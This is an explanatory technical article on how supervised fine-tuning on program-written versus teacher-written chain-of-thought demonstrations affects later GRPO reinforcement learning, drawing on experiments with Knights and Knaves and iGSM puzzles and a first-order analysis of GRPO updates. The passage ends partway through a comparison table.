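# Why accurate, coherent chain-of-thought demonstrations can still fail to prepare a language model for reinforcement learning

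## How imitation and reinforcement learning are combined to train reasoning models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws the next token from those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. For an arithmetic word problem, the chain might name an unknown quantity, compute it and use the result in the next line. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), short chains like this typically come from pretraining (initial training on a very large body of text) and from imitation. The much longer chains of recent models began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers obtained them with large-scale reinforcement learning.

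Developers usually train reasoning models in two stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is given demonstrations, each containing a problem, a written chain of reasoning and an answer, and learns to predict the reasoning and answer token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself, and training makes attempts whose answers pass an automatic check more likely. The model produced by SFT, from which RL begins, is the starting checkpoint. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) describes this sequence as the dominant one in industry, and DeepSeek-R1's developers followed it by running a "cold-start" round of SFT before RL.

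At a minimum, SFT teaches the model what an attempt should look like. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models that use tools such as search, credits SFT with teaching the task interface, the valid output format and the basic actions, and RL with most of the gain in ability. On search tasks without SFT, RL lowered the share of validly formatted outputs, and more attempts reached the length limit.

### What imitation optimises

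For a problem $q$ and a demonstration made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and the average runs over the training set. Each term is the cost of one token. If the model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9, the cost is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The model always predicts the next token from the demonstration's own earlier text, never from text it wrote itself.

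The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss sums over tokens without distinguishing the important ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient at a single position pushes the probability of the demonstrated token towards 1 and that of every other token towards 0. The push is stronger where the model found the demonstrated token unlikely, but an unlikely token may only reflect a choice of wording. In one of the paper's examples, the solution stays correct when "determine" replaces "calculate" but fails when "break" replaces "consider". SFT penalises probability on both replacements in the same way.

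To find out how many tokens matter, Ruan and colleagues took correct solutions written by the model itself. At each position they replaced the original token with the model's second and third most probable tokens, let the model finish the solution each time, and counted the original as critical if every substitute led to a wrong answer. Usually fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. Training on those alone gave Qwen2.5-7B an average of 59.2% on eleven mathematics benchmarks, against 52.8% for ordinary SFT on the same solutions. For LLaMA3.1-8B the difference was only half a point, so the benefit varies a lot by model. Still, much of the wording that SFT trains a model to reproduce could evidently have been different without making the answer wrong.

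The training loss is also hard to interpret because it averages routine words together with those that matter more to the reasoning. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The average loss was lower on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, largely because they contained more routine text such as "3 + 2 = 5". On words where the reasoning changes direction, the losses for the two sets of solutions were close.

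### Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward

RL does not use demonstrations. The model receives a problem and samples an attempt, called a rollout. A program then compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the logic puzzles in *Tailored Primitive Initialization Is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the program matches strings and gives a 1 only if the role of every character in the puzzle is right. The steps before the answer do not affect the reward, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

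A widely used algorithm for turning these rewards into training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of $N$ attempts at the same problem and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update makes tokens more probable if their attempt has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts, while Liu and colleagues used groups of 8 or 16. For a group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

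| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) also derive this in *Behavior Injection*. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If one attempt succeeds and seven fail, the update strongly reinforces the success.

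Such wasted groups are common enough that engineers work around them. *DAPO* (2025), an RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every group whose attempts are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step to the system's other changes raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 42 to 50. Filtering saves computation, but it cannot produce a correct attempt when the model has not made one. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. RL therefore depends heavily on what the starting checkpoint can already solve occasionally.

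GRPO also makes rare successes harder to reinforce, because it limits how far one round of updates can usefully raise a token's probability relative to its old value. *DAPO* points out that with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit has no effect on a token at 0.9.

### Three measures of a starting checkpoint

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right; pass@8 is thus the chance that a GRPO group of eight contains any success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Sample $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

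$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose that one attempt in four is correct and $k$ is 2. Four attempts form six pairs, three of which leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 25% and compute 1 − 0.75², which gives 44%. This shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

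Two models can rank in opposite orders on pass@1 and pass@k. An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model has a pass@1 of 53%, compared with 13% for the second. With 20 attempts per problem, the second model scores higher, at about 84% compared with about 67%, because the first almost never solves the hardest problem.

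Policy entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. At one position it is $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the model's entropy as the average over all positions in its sampled responses. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in initial GRPO runs, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. When all the responses in a group are identical, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

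*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls entropy a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths. That seems too strong, because a model that splits its probability between "calculate" and "determine" on every line has high entropy but may still follow only one reasoning path.

Coverage concerns where the probability goes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing a model $\hat\pi$ with a reference distribution $\pi$ of responses:

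$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y$ a response drawn from the reference. The quantity is the share of reference responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the reference is, so a low value means good coverage. If the reference produces some solution 10% of the time and the model produces it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the solution counts as missed at $N = 50$ and as covered at $N = 200$. If the reference distribution is good at the task, a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when sampling about $N$ attempts and keeping the best. For GRPO the theory is less settled, and the paper reports only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. In a graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse during training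 while the model's average fit to the data kept improving.

Yao and colleagues use the word less formally, to mean the range of reasoning text a checkpoint is likely to produce. In RL research, it generally means how much probability the starting checkpoint gives to useful lines of reasoning, including those that lead to correct answers.

### Rule-based traces

Demonstrations can come from people, a program or a stronger model. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. A rule-based trace is a demonstration written by a program that solves the problem with a fixed procedure and fixed sentence templates. Such traces suit two families of synthetic problems, Knights and Knaves and iGSM. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. iGSM consists of grade-school word problems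 in which each quantity depends on others.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives a small puzzle. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight; Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A program can first assume that Zoey is a knight. Oliver must then be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is a contradiction. If Zoey is a knave, Oliver is a knight and there is no contradiction. In the traces that Yao and colleagues used, the program reports each step with one of a few stock sentences, such as "No contradiction is found in their claim that", followed by the claim. Their iGSM traces go through the quantities in an order that allows each one to be computed, giving it a letter and working out its value.

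Traces written by a program look ideal because they contain no errors, never vary in style, and take almost no effort to produce once the program exists. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) recommends records of program execution as a "verifiable and error-free alternative" to reasoning written by models, although its method then has a model rewrite the records as natural prose. A second program can also check the traces line by line, since iGSM, for example, exposes exactly which quantities a correct solution should use. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed format for its SFT traces so that a checker can find each claim by its position.

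### From better demonstrations to a better final model

The case for using such traces rests on two assumptions: that better demonstrations lead to a higher score after SFT, and that a higher score after SFT leads to a better model after RL. Kang and colleagues find the second assumption, stated or implied, throughout the literature. The way companies are organised reinforces it, since separate teams often run the two stages and each optimises its own metric. RL is also expensive, which makes the SFT score an attractive substitute for measuring performance after RL, the result developers want.

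Liu and colleagues built seven SFT datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and ran RL from several of the resulting models. The models that scored higher after SFT still scored higher after RL, though the gap narrowed considerably, and the result depended on a well-chosen sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are). But the larger datasets had both more problems and more solutions per problem, so SFT scores and the variety of the demonstrations probably rose together.

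Other researchers have found that better performance after SFT does not always lead to better performance after RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after identical RL, models from stronger SFT checkpoints can finish well below models from weaker ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) finds no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. These results need not contradict Liu and colleagues, because a developer can also raise the SFT score by repeating the same examples, which adds no variety.

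"Good demonstrations" can mean demonstrations that are correct, that produce a high score after SFT, or that lead to a large gain from RL. Correctness depends only on the data, so it can be checked before any training. But training on correct demonstrations does not even guarantee that the model will write correct text. Puduppully (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models only on valid iGSM traces. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of those faulty traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

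The SFT score measures the starting checkpoint, and it changes with the student and the length of training even with the same demonstrations. The gain from RL is the difference between accuracy before and after, so it can be large simply because the model started low. *PriFT* (2026) compares ordinary SFT with DFT, a variant that scales each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. DFT produced the stronger checkpoint, but RL improved it less than the ordinary SFT checkpoint, which gained substantially. Rule-based traces are correct by construction and gave good SFT scores on iGSM, but Yao and colleagues found them a poor starting point for RL.

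## Experiments with rule-based traces on synthetic puzzles

The most direct evidence against rule-based traces comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained small models on different sets of demonstrations for the same kinds of puzzle and then put every model through the same RL. Six months earlier, Cen and colleagues, whose team shared two members with Yao's, had found that adding a few sentences to program-written traces can turn a small gain from RL into a very large one. Both teams used artificial problems, which a program can generate in any number, with known answers and adjustable difficulty. Facts memorised in pretraining are of little help in solving them.

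### How the two generators work

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built the Knights and Knaves benchmark that Yao and colleagues used. Let $B_i$ stand for "person $i$ is a knight" and $S_i$ for the statement that person $i$ makes. A solution gives each $B_i$ a value, true or false, so that

$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1) \land (B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2) \land \dots \land (B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

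comes out true. Every knight has then said something true, and every knave something false. One component of the program invents statements by joining simple claims with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". A solver finds the answer, and a separate component, the Reasoner, writes out steps in imitation of a person's reasoning. The program then puts everything into English with random names and sentence templates. There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ people, so a search through every possibility covers 256 cases for eight people and 8,192 for thirteen.

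iGSM comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), whose purpose was to test whether models can learn grade-school mathematics by real generalisation, without leaked test problems or memorised templates to lean on. Puduppully gives a short example. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, so 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, which is 21 again. How many organs does the marsh have? No sentence gives the number of organs in a manatee, so the solver must work out that it is the ilea plus the glands, 39, and then multiply by 21 manatees to get 819. The problem also gives the number of walruses in an estuary, which has no bearing on the answer.

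The program's trace for this problem defines only the five quantities needed to answer the question, so it leaves out the walruses. A problem's difficulty is the number of operations in its trace, which is five here. The original benchmark keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, which makes the answer 14. Cen and colleagues, and later Yao and colleagues, dropped this rule because their base models were bad at remainders and a small set of demonstrations did not fix that.

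### Two correct traces for one puzzle

Correct traces for the same puzzle can ask very different things of a student. Suppose that A says B is a knave, B says C is a knight, and C says that A and B are of different kinds. The only solution is that A is a knave while B and C are knights. A program that prints just the successful line of reasoning, in stock sentences like those of the benchmark, would write:

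> Assume A is a knave. No contradiction is found in their false claim that B is a knave. Assume B is a knight. No contradiction is found in their claim that C is a knight. Assume C is a knight. No contradiction is found in their claim that A and B are of different kinds.

A trace that includes the failed branch could run as follows:

> Assume A is a knight. Then B is a knave, as A says. B's claim that C is a knight is false, so C is a knave. But C says A and B are of different kinds, which is true, and a knave never tells the truth. So A is not a knight. Go back and assume A is a knave. Then A's claim is false, so B is a knight. B's claim is true, so C is a knight. C's claim is also true, because A and B differ.

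Both traces are correct, but they differ in what the student has to predict after the words "Assume A is a". In the bare trace the next word is "knave", and nothing written so far supports it. The contradiction that rules out "knight" comes only at C, two deductions later, so the student must either do the whole search without writing it out or guess. In the longer trace the next word can be "knight" in every puzzle, and what comes later follows from text already written.

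The two students would also behave differently during RL. A student trained on bare traces will sometimes guess "knight" and arrive at C in a situation that no demonstration covered. It will probably write that there is no contradiction, because that always came next in its training traces, and get the answer wrong. The student trained on the longer trace gives some probability to going back, so RL can reinforce that behavior.

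Rule-based traces for Knights and Knaves do include dead ends, so leaving them out probably doesn't explain why these traces fail. The real generator's output is closer to the longer trace than to the bare one. In a seven-person example from Yao and colleagues, the program writes that Jacob "cannot be a knight, because this would contradict" his own statement, and then assumes that he is a knave. It does the same for another character, Amelia. Each dead end takes one sentence, and the program never has to abandon a longer chain because its opening assumption is correct. But Xie and colleagues mention that a model trained on such traces sometimes got stuck on two-person puzzles, endlessly listing assumptions and contradictions, so rejected assumptions must be common in the data.

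These dead ends differ from the one in the longer trace above. In "Jacob cannot be a knight, because", the conclusion comes before the reason, so the student has to do the check before writing it down. The iGSM traces contain no dead ends, because they include only quantities that the question needs, and the program reaches each one only when it can be computed.

### Rule-based traces against a teacher's solutions

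Yao and colleagues used four base models: Llama3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion. They trained each model for four passes over 8,000 demonstrations, then ran RL on 10,000 problems with 16 attempts per problem. For RL they used DAPO's version of GRPO, which raises the limit on growth in a token's probability from the usual 20% to 28%. They repeated the runs with three random seeds.

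On two of the three tasks, the RL problems were harder than those in the demonstrations, as happens in practice when worked solutions exist only for easier problems.

| Task | Demonstrations | RL and main test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 4–8 characters | 7–11 characters | 12–13 characters |
| iGSM-medium | 15–20 operations | 15–20 operations | 21–25 operations |
| iGSM-hard | 15–20 operations | 25–30 operations | 31–35 operations |

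The researchers compared the rule-based set with several others, all of which relied on a large teacher model, DeepSeek-V3. They made the simplest by asking the teacher to reason step by step, and another by telling it to use four habits that earlier work had linked to successful RL, including reflection and setting subgoals. They also tried re-distillation, in which a student trained on the four-habit set wrote new solutions. They mixed these with the originals to bring the data closer to how the student writes.

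The last set came from Tailor, the method Yao and colleagues propose. Students first attempt some problems. The teacher then compares one successful attempt with three failed ones and uses the differences to write an instruction for better reasoning. Yao and colleagues call these instructions reasoning primitives. In the main experiments, 25 of them guided the teacher as it wrote the demonstrations.

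On Knights and Knaves, Llama and Qwen models first trained on rule-based traces did poorly after RL. Models first trained on the teacher's ordinary step-by-step solutions, or on its four-habit solutions, gained far more. Tailor did best on both the main test and the larger puzzles. The teacher was right about 95% of the time, and the researchers kept its mistakes, so roughly 400 of its 8,000 demonstrations ended in a wrong answer. These demonstrations still prepared the student models for RL better than 8,000 error-free rule-based traces.

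iGSM was much harder for the teacher, which solved only about a quarter of the problems. This time the researchers threw the wrong solutions away and kept the set at 8,000, which at that success rate takes something like 32,000 attempts. The rule-based traces did well at first, with SFT accuracy among the best of the methods, but RL added little. The four-habit set gave better results after RL, and Tailor usually gave the best. All the demonstrations in this comparison ended in correct answers, so errors in the answers cannot explain the gap. Nor can the teacher's skill at the task, at least in any simple way: the program never fails on iGSM, and the teacher failed three times out of four.

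The ranking had exceptions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on iGSM, the four-habit set was slightly better than Tailor, and Yao and colleagues suspect that such a small model could not learn 25 different ways of reasoning. Re-distilled data helped modestly with SFT on Knights and Knaves but fell behind after RL.

#### Varying the teacher's demonstrations

Yao and colleagues attribute these results to coverage. The comparison between program-written and teacher-written demonstrations is weak evidence for this, because the two kinds of text differ in many ways. Two of the paper's ablations (experiments that vary one factor at a time) are more informative, because the same teacher wrote all the demonstrations used in them.

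In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of primitives from 4 to 25 while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. With Llama3.2-1B on iGSM-medium, accuracy after RL rose as the number of primitives increased. This fits the coverage explanation, although a larger set is also more likely to include one or two especially useful primitives. Dropping primitives one at a time from the full set would help to distinguish these two explanations.

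In the other, they raised the teacher's sampling temperature on Knights and Knaves, which makes its solutions more varied. Results after RL generally improved up to a point, but at a temperature of 1.6 the demonstrations were so bad that the student learned no usable reasoning from them, and its accuracy after RL was close to zero. So variety helps only while the text makes sense, and correctness still matters.

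Yao and colleagues also used text embeddings to measure how similar the demonstrations for each problem were. Tailor's were the least alike, followed by the four-habit solutions and then the ordinary ones. During RL, students trained on the ordinary and four-habit sets kept a high policy entropy but earned less reward than those trained on Tailor's. The researchers suggest that these students' outputs varied in individual words but not in strategy. That is plausible, but neither policy entropy nor embedding similarity cleanly separates wording from strategy.

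The choice of RL algorithm does not seem to matter much. With GRPO instead of DAPO, Tailor again had the largest gain and the best final result for Llama3.2-1B on iGSM-medium.

### Adding new behaviours to the same traces

Cen and colleagues came close to testing whether demonstrations fail simply because a program wrote them, although their aim was to promote their own method, BRIDGE. They had a program add three behaviours to program-written iGSM traces. If program authorship were the whole problem, the modified traces should not do well.

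- **Subgoal computation** splits arithmetic into single operations. Where the plain trace has 13 + 5 + 6 = 24, the new one has 13 + 5 + 6 = 18 + 6 = 24. This applies to every step.
- **Information analysis** restates what the problem says about a quantity before computing it.
- **Reflection** starts on a quantity too early, notes that something it depends on is still unknown, and returns to the main line.

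The program inserted analysis and reflection with a probability of 0.1. The new sentences are templates, like the ones around them, and were written without a teacher model. The plain traces already varied in wording, because Cen and colleagues had rewritten iGSM's single "Define ... as ..." sentence into a range of phrasings, such as "let's denote it as" and "we can then calculate".

The plain set and the BRIDGE set each had 2,000 demonstrations. Two other sets had 8,000 each, because the researchers added three new versions of every example. For one set, they shuffled the sentences of the problem. For the other, they put the solution steps in a different valid order each time. They trained for five passes over each set, then ran GRPO with 32 attempts per problem.

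Cen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on PromptBench, whose arithmetic problems define quantities with meaningless names such as "aab" in terms of one another. The plain and BRIDGE sets had 5,000 demonstrations, and the other two had 10,000. The demonstrations covered problems with four levels of dependency. RL used problems with up to five levels, and all test problems had five.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RL on the main tests.

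| Task and model | Plain traces | Shuffled problem sentences | Reordered steps | Added behaviours (BRIDGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, Qwen-1.5B | 40.2 → 46.2 | 46.6 → 60.4 | 33.2 → 46.2 | 44.8 → 91.4 |
| iGSM, Qwen-3B | 38.0 → 57.2 | 38.0 → 62.4 | 45.6 → 60.6 | 59.2 → 89.6 |
| iGSM, Llama-1B | 29.6 → 31.0 | 32.4 → 39.0 | 31.0 → 33.6 | 40.4 → 64.6 |
| PromptBench, Qwen-1.5B | 13.6 → 37.8 | 16.8 → 41.2 | 18.6 → 34.2 | 2.2 → 55.2 |
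| PromptBench, Llama-1B | 12.6 → 27.8 | 11.2 → 28.6 | 9.2 → 25.2 | 6.0 → 47.6 |

The iGSM tests had 500 problems each, so sampling error alone is about two points and the small differences in those rows mean little. BRIDGE's advantage is far too large for sampling error to explain. It also carried over to longer iGSM problems with 25 operations, where Qwen-1.5B reached 83.0% after starting from BRIDGE and 36.4% after starting from plain traces.

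Reordering the steps did surprisingly little. It gave the student four times as many traces and variety in how a solution could proceed, but Qwen-1.5B still finished at 46.2%, the same as with plain traces. On PromptBench, both models finished lower with the reordered traces than with the plain ones. The extra traces were all valid routes to the answer with no detours, so a student would have learned many correct routes but not how to recover from a mistake. Diverse demonstrations therefore need to differ in more than their text.

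Choosing the starting checkpoint by its SFT score would have picked the worse one on PromptBench with Qwen-1.5B. The BRIDGE checkpoint solved 2.2% of problems before RL, compared with 13.6% for the plain checkpoint, but finished more than 17 points ahead after RL. Sampling 32 attempts per problem makes it easier for RL to learn from such a low start. If the model solved every problem 2.2% of the time, about half of the groups of 32 would contain at least one success, compared with about 16% of groups of eight. Some of the RL problems were also easier than the test problems.

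#### Which behaviours did the work

Cen and colleagues also trained models on iGSM with one behaviour at a time. With Qwen-1.5B, subgoal computation raised accuracy after SFT, and each of the three behaviours increased the gain from RL. With Llama-1B, each behaviour also beat the plain traces, but the extra gain from RL was marginal, and only the full combination produced a large improvement. Setting the probability of inserting analysis and reflection sentences to zero made the final result worse, but all the settings above zero gave similar results. Occasional examples of these behaviours are apparently enough, and RL can then adjust how often the model uses them.

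Reflection made the student more exploratory by raising its policy entropy. Subgoal computation and analysis instead made the demonstrations easier for the student to predict, lowering its perplexity on them. Part of BRIDGE's advantage may therefore come from steps that a small model can carry out reliably, rather than from coverage. If one wrong step ruins a 20-step solution, raising the success rate of each step from 96% to 99.5% raises the success rate of the whole solution from about 44% to about 90%.

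Only groups that mix right and wrong attempts contribute to a GRPO update. Cen and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 2,000 iGSM problems and found that the BRIDGE checkpoints had the largest share of mixed results. Reordering the steps had mostly added problems that the model got right all eight times. But mixed results cannot be the full explanation, because running RL on the plain checkpoint with only the problems it had solved between one and seven times out of eight did not improve on ordinary RL. The researchers' formula for progress in RL also includes how much an update on one problem helps with others, and they estimate that the added behaviours increased this too.

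### What else differs between the demonstration sets

The experiments support Yao and colleagues' modest claim that accuracy and consistency are not enough to make demonstrations good preparation for RL, since a single clear counterexample establishes it. Their iGSM result is a better counterexample than their Knights and Knaves result because the rule-based checkpoint was good by the usual measure and still gained little from RL.

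On Knights and Knaves, Yao and colleagues' students may have failed to learn the traces. Xie and colleagues found that Llama3-8B struggled when trained on up to 1,000 program-written traces, which they attributed to limited capacity, while GPT-4o-mini learned from the same traces. Yao and colleagues later used more demonstrations, but all their students were much smaller than Llama3-8B. If those students still answered few puzzles correctly after SFT, RL would have had few correct answers to reinforce, however varied their reasoning was.

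The rule-based set may also have repeated the same traces, which is a more troublesome possibility. Yao and colleagues built their 8,000 demonstrations from 1,000 seed problems on iGSM and 500 on Knights and Knaves, or 8 and 16 solutions per problem. A teacher sampling at a temperature of 0.5 will write 16 somewhat different solutions to one puzzle, but a program with a fixed procedure may print the same solution 16 times. Yao and colleagues don't say whether the rule-based set used the same seeds. If it did, and the program made no random choices, each Knights and Knaves trace appeared 64 times over the four passes, and repetition would explain part of the result. If the set had 8,000 different puzzles, it covered a wider range of problems than the teacher's sets and still did worse, which would strengthen the finding. Counting the distinct traces in the rule-based set would show whether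 they were repeated.

Repetition can hardly explain the difference Cen and colleagues found between plain and BRIDGE traces, since the two sets were the same size and received the same number of passes. A shortage of problems might still explain why the plain traces did so badly. Puduppully trained a model of only 124 million parameters from scratch on plain traces for an unending supply of fresh iGSM problems. It solved practically every problem with up to 15 operations, the range it had trained on, and 83.3% of those with 20. Qwen-1.5B, which has more than ten times as many parameters but trained on only 2,000 plain traces, solved 40.2% at 20 operations. The two setups are only loosely comparable, since they differ in their arithmetic and in much else, but the results suggest that plain traces contain what a model needs to learn the task, provided they cover enough problems. Puduppully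 did not run RL, so whether such a model would gain from it is unknown.

The traces also differ in length, because the program writes one short sentence per step while a teacher can restate the problem, check a result or explain a choice. Longer text gives the student more computation per problem and more points at which its attempts can diverge. BRIDGE does not control for length, since all three behaviours add words. Padding the plain traces to the same length with uninformative sentences would test whether the advantage depends on length.

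The teacher's prose is also probably closer to what the student saw in pretraining. Re-distillation moves the data even closer, and its weak results after RL suggest that closeness is not enough. But Yao and colleagues applied re-distillation to the four-habit demonstrations, not the rule-based ones. The missing experiment is to have DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase the rule-based traces without changing any steps. If the paraphrased traces prepared students well for RL, the problem would be the style of the original traces, and otherwise it would be their steps.

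BRIDGE shows that a student can do without the teacher's knowledge. The behaviours came from templates written by people who understood how iGSM problems are built. That understanding is easy to get for a synthetic puzzle, because the generator records the dependencies. Most real mathematics problems have no comparable record, which is the main practical argument for having a teacher discover useful ways of reasoning, as Tailor does.

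Both teams used the rule-based traces as a baseline that their own method was supposed to beat, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. The student models also had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A larger model might have learned behaviors such as backtracking during pretraining that 8,000 terse traces would not erase, in which case the choice of demonstrations would matter less than it did here.

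## Theory of what reinforcement learning needs from its starting point

Cen and colleagues used a formula to help choose which behaviours to add to iGSM traces. The formula estimates how much one GRPO update on one problem improves the model on the others, and helps explain why checkpoints with similar accuracy can gain very different amounts from RL. Other researchers have studied how imitation affects what RL can later achieve, including whether a model trained only on correct steps can learn to recover from wrong ones. Their proofs concern models far simpler than a language model, so how far they apply to rule-based traces depends on the details of each setting.

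### The effect of one update

Suppose that GRPO samples $N$ rollouts for a problem $q$ and $n$ of them are correct, and let $\alpha = n/N$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward is $\alpha$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. The advantages of a correct and a wrong rollout are then

$$A_+ = \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

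Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make rollout $o_i$ more probable. GRPO multiplies each of these directions by the rollout's advantage and averages the results. A share $\alpha$ of the rollouts is correct, so their total weight is $\alpha \cdot A_+ = \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. The wrong rollouts have the same total weight with a minus sign. The gradient of the GRPO objective $\mathcal{J}$ on this problem is therefore

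$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(q) = \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\left(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\right)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the averages over correct and wrong rollouts. The update moves the model towards its average correct attempt and away from its average wrong one.

The remaining step is to work out what this does to the whole problem set $Q$. The update changes the parameters by $\eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(q)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives an improvement of about $\eta \langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(Q), \nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(q) \rangle$. Writing out both gradients gives Proposition 3.1 of Cen and colleagues:

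$$\Delta \mathcal{J}(Q) \approx \eta \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\; \mathbb{E}_{q', o'}\!\left[A(q',o')\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{K}(o', o_{i+}) - \frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{j=1}^{N-n} \mathcal{K}(o', o_{j-})\right)\right]$$

Here $o'$ is an attempt at another problem $q'$, and $\mathcal{K}(o', o)$ is the inner product of the two attempts' gradients. It is positive when making $o$ more probable also makes $o'$ more probable. An update helps most if correct attempts at one problem have a large $\mathcal{K}$ with correct attempts at others, and wrong attempts do not.

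The derivation assumes on-policy training, in which the model takes one gradient step on each batch of rollouts and then samples new ones. GRPO's limit on changes in token probability then has no effect. The derivation also assumes a small step and a small KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy. Cen and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and took one step per batch, so their runs roughly fit these assumptions. But the formula covers only one plain gradient step, and a typical run takes hundreds of steps.

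*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same expression for the update and calls $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$ its length. This is slightly imprecise, because the update's length also depends on the length of $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$. Two checkpoints with the same $\alpha$ can get updates of very different sizes, depending on how much their correct attempts differ from their wrong ones.

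### A better score with nothing to learn from

Of two hypothetical starting checkpoints, Model A always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every problem 40% of the time. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ attempts at a problem includes both successes and failures as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate on that problem. The table uses groups of eight and adds a less extreme version of Model A.

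| Model | Success rate per problem | Pass@1 | Mixed groups | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| A, less extreme | 98% on half, 2% on half | 50% | 15% | 0.14 |
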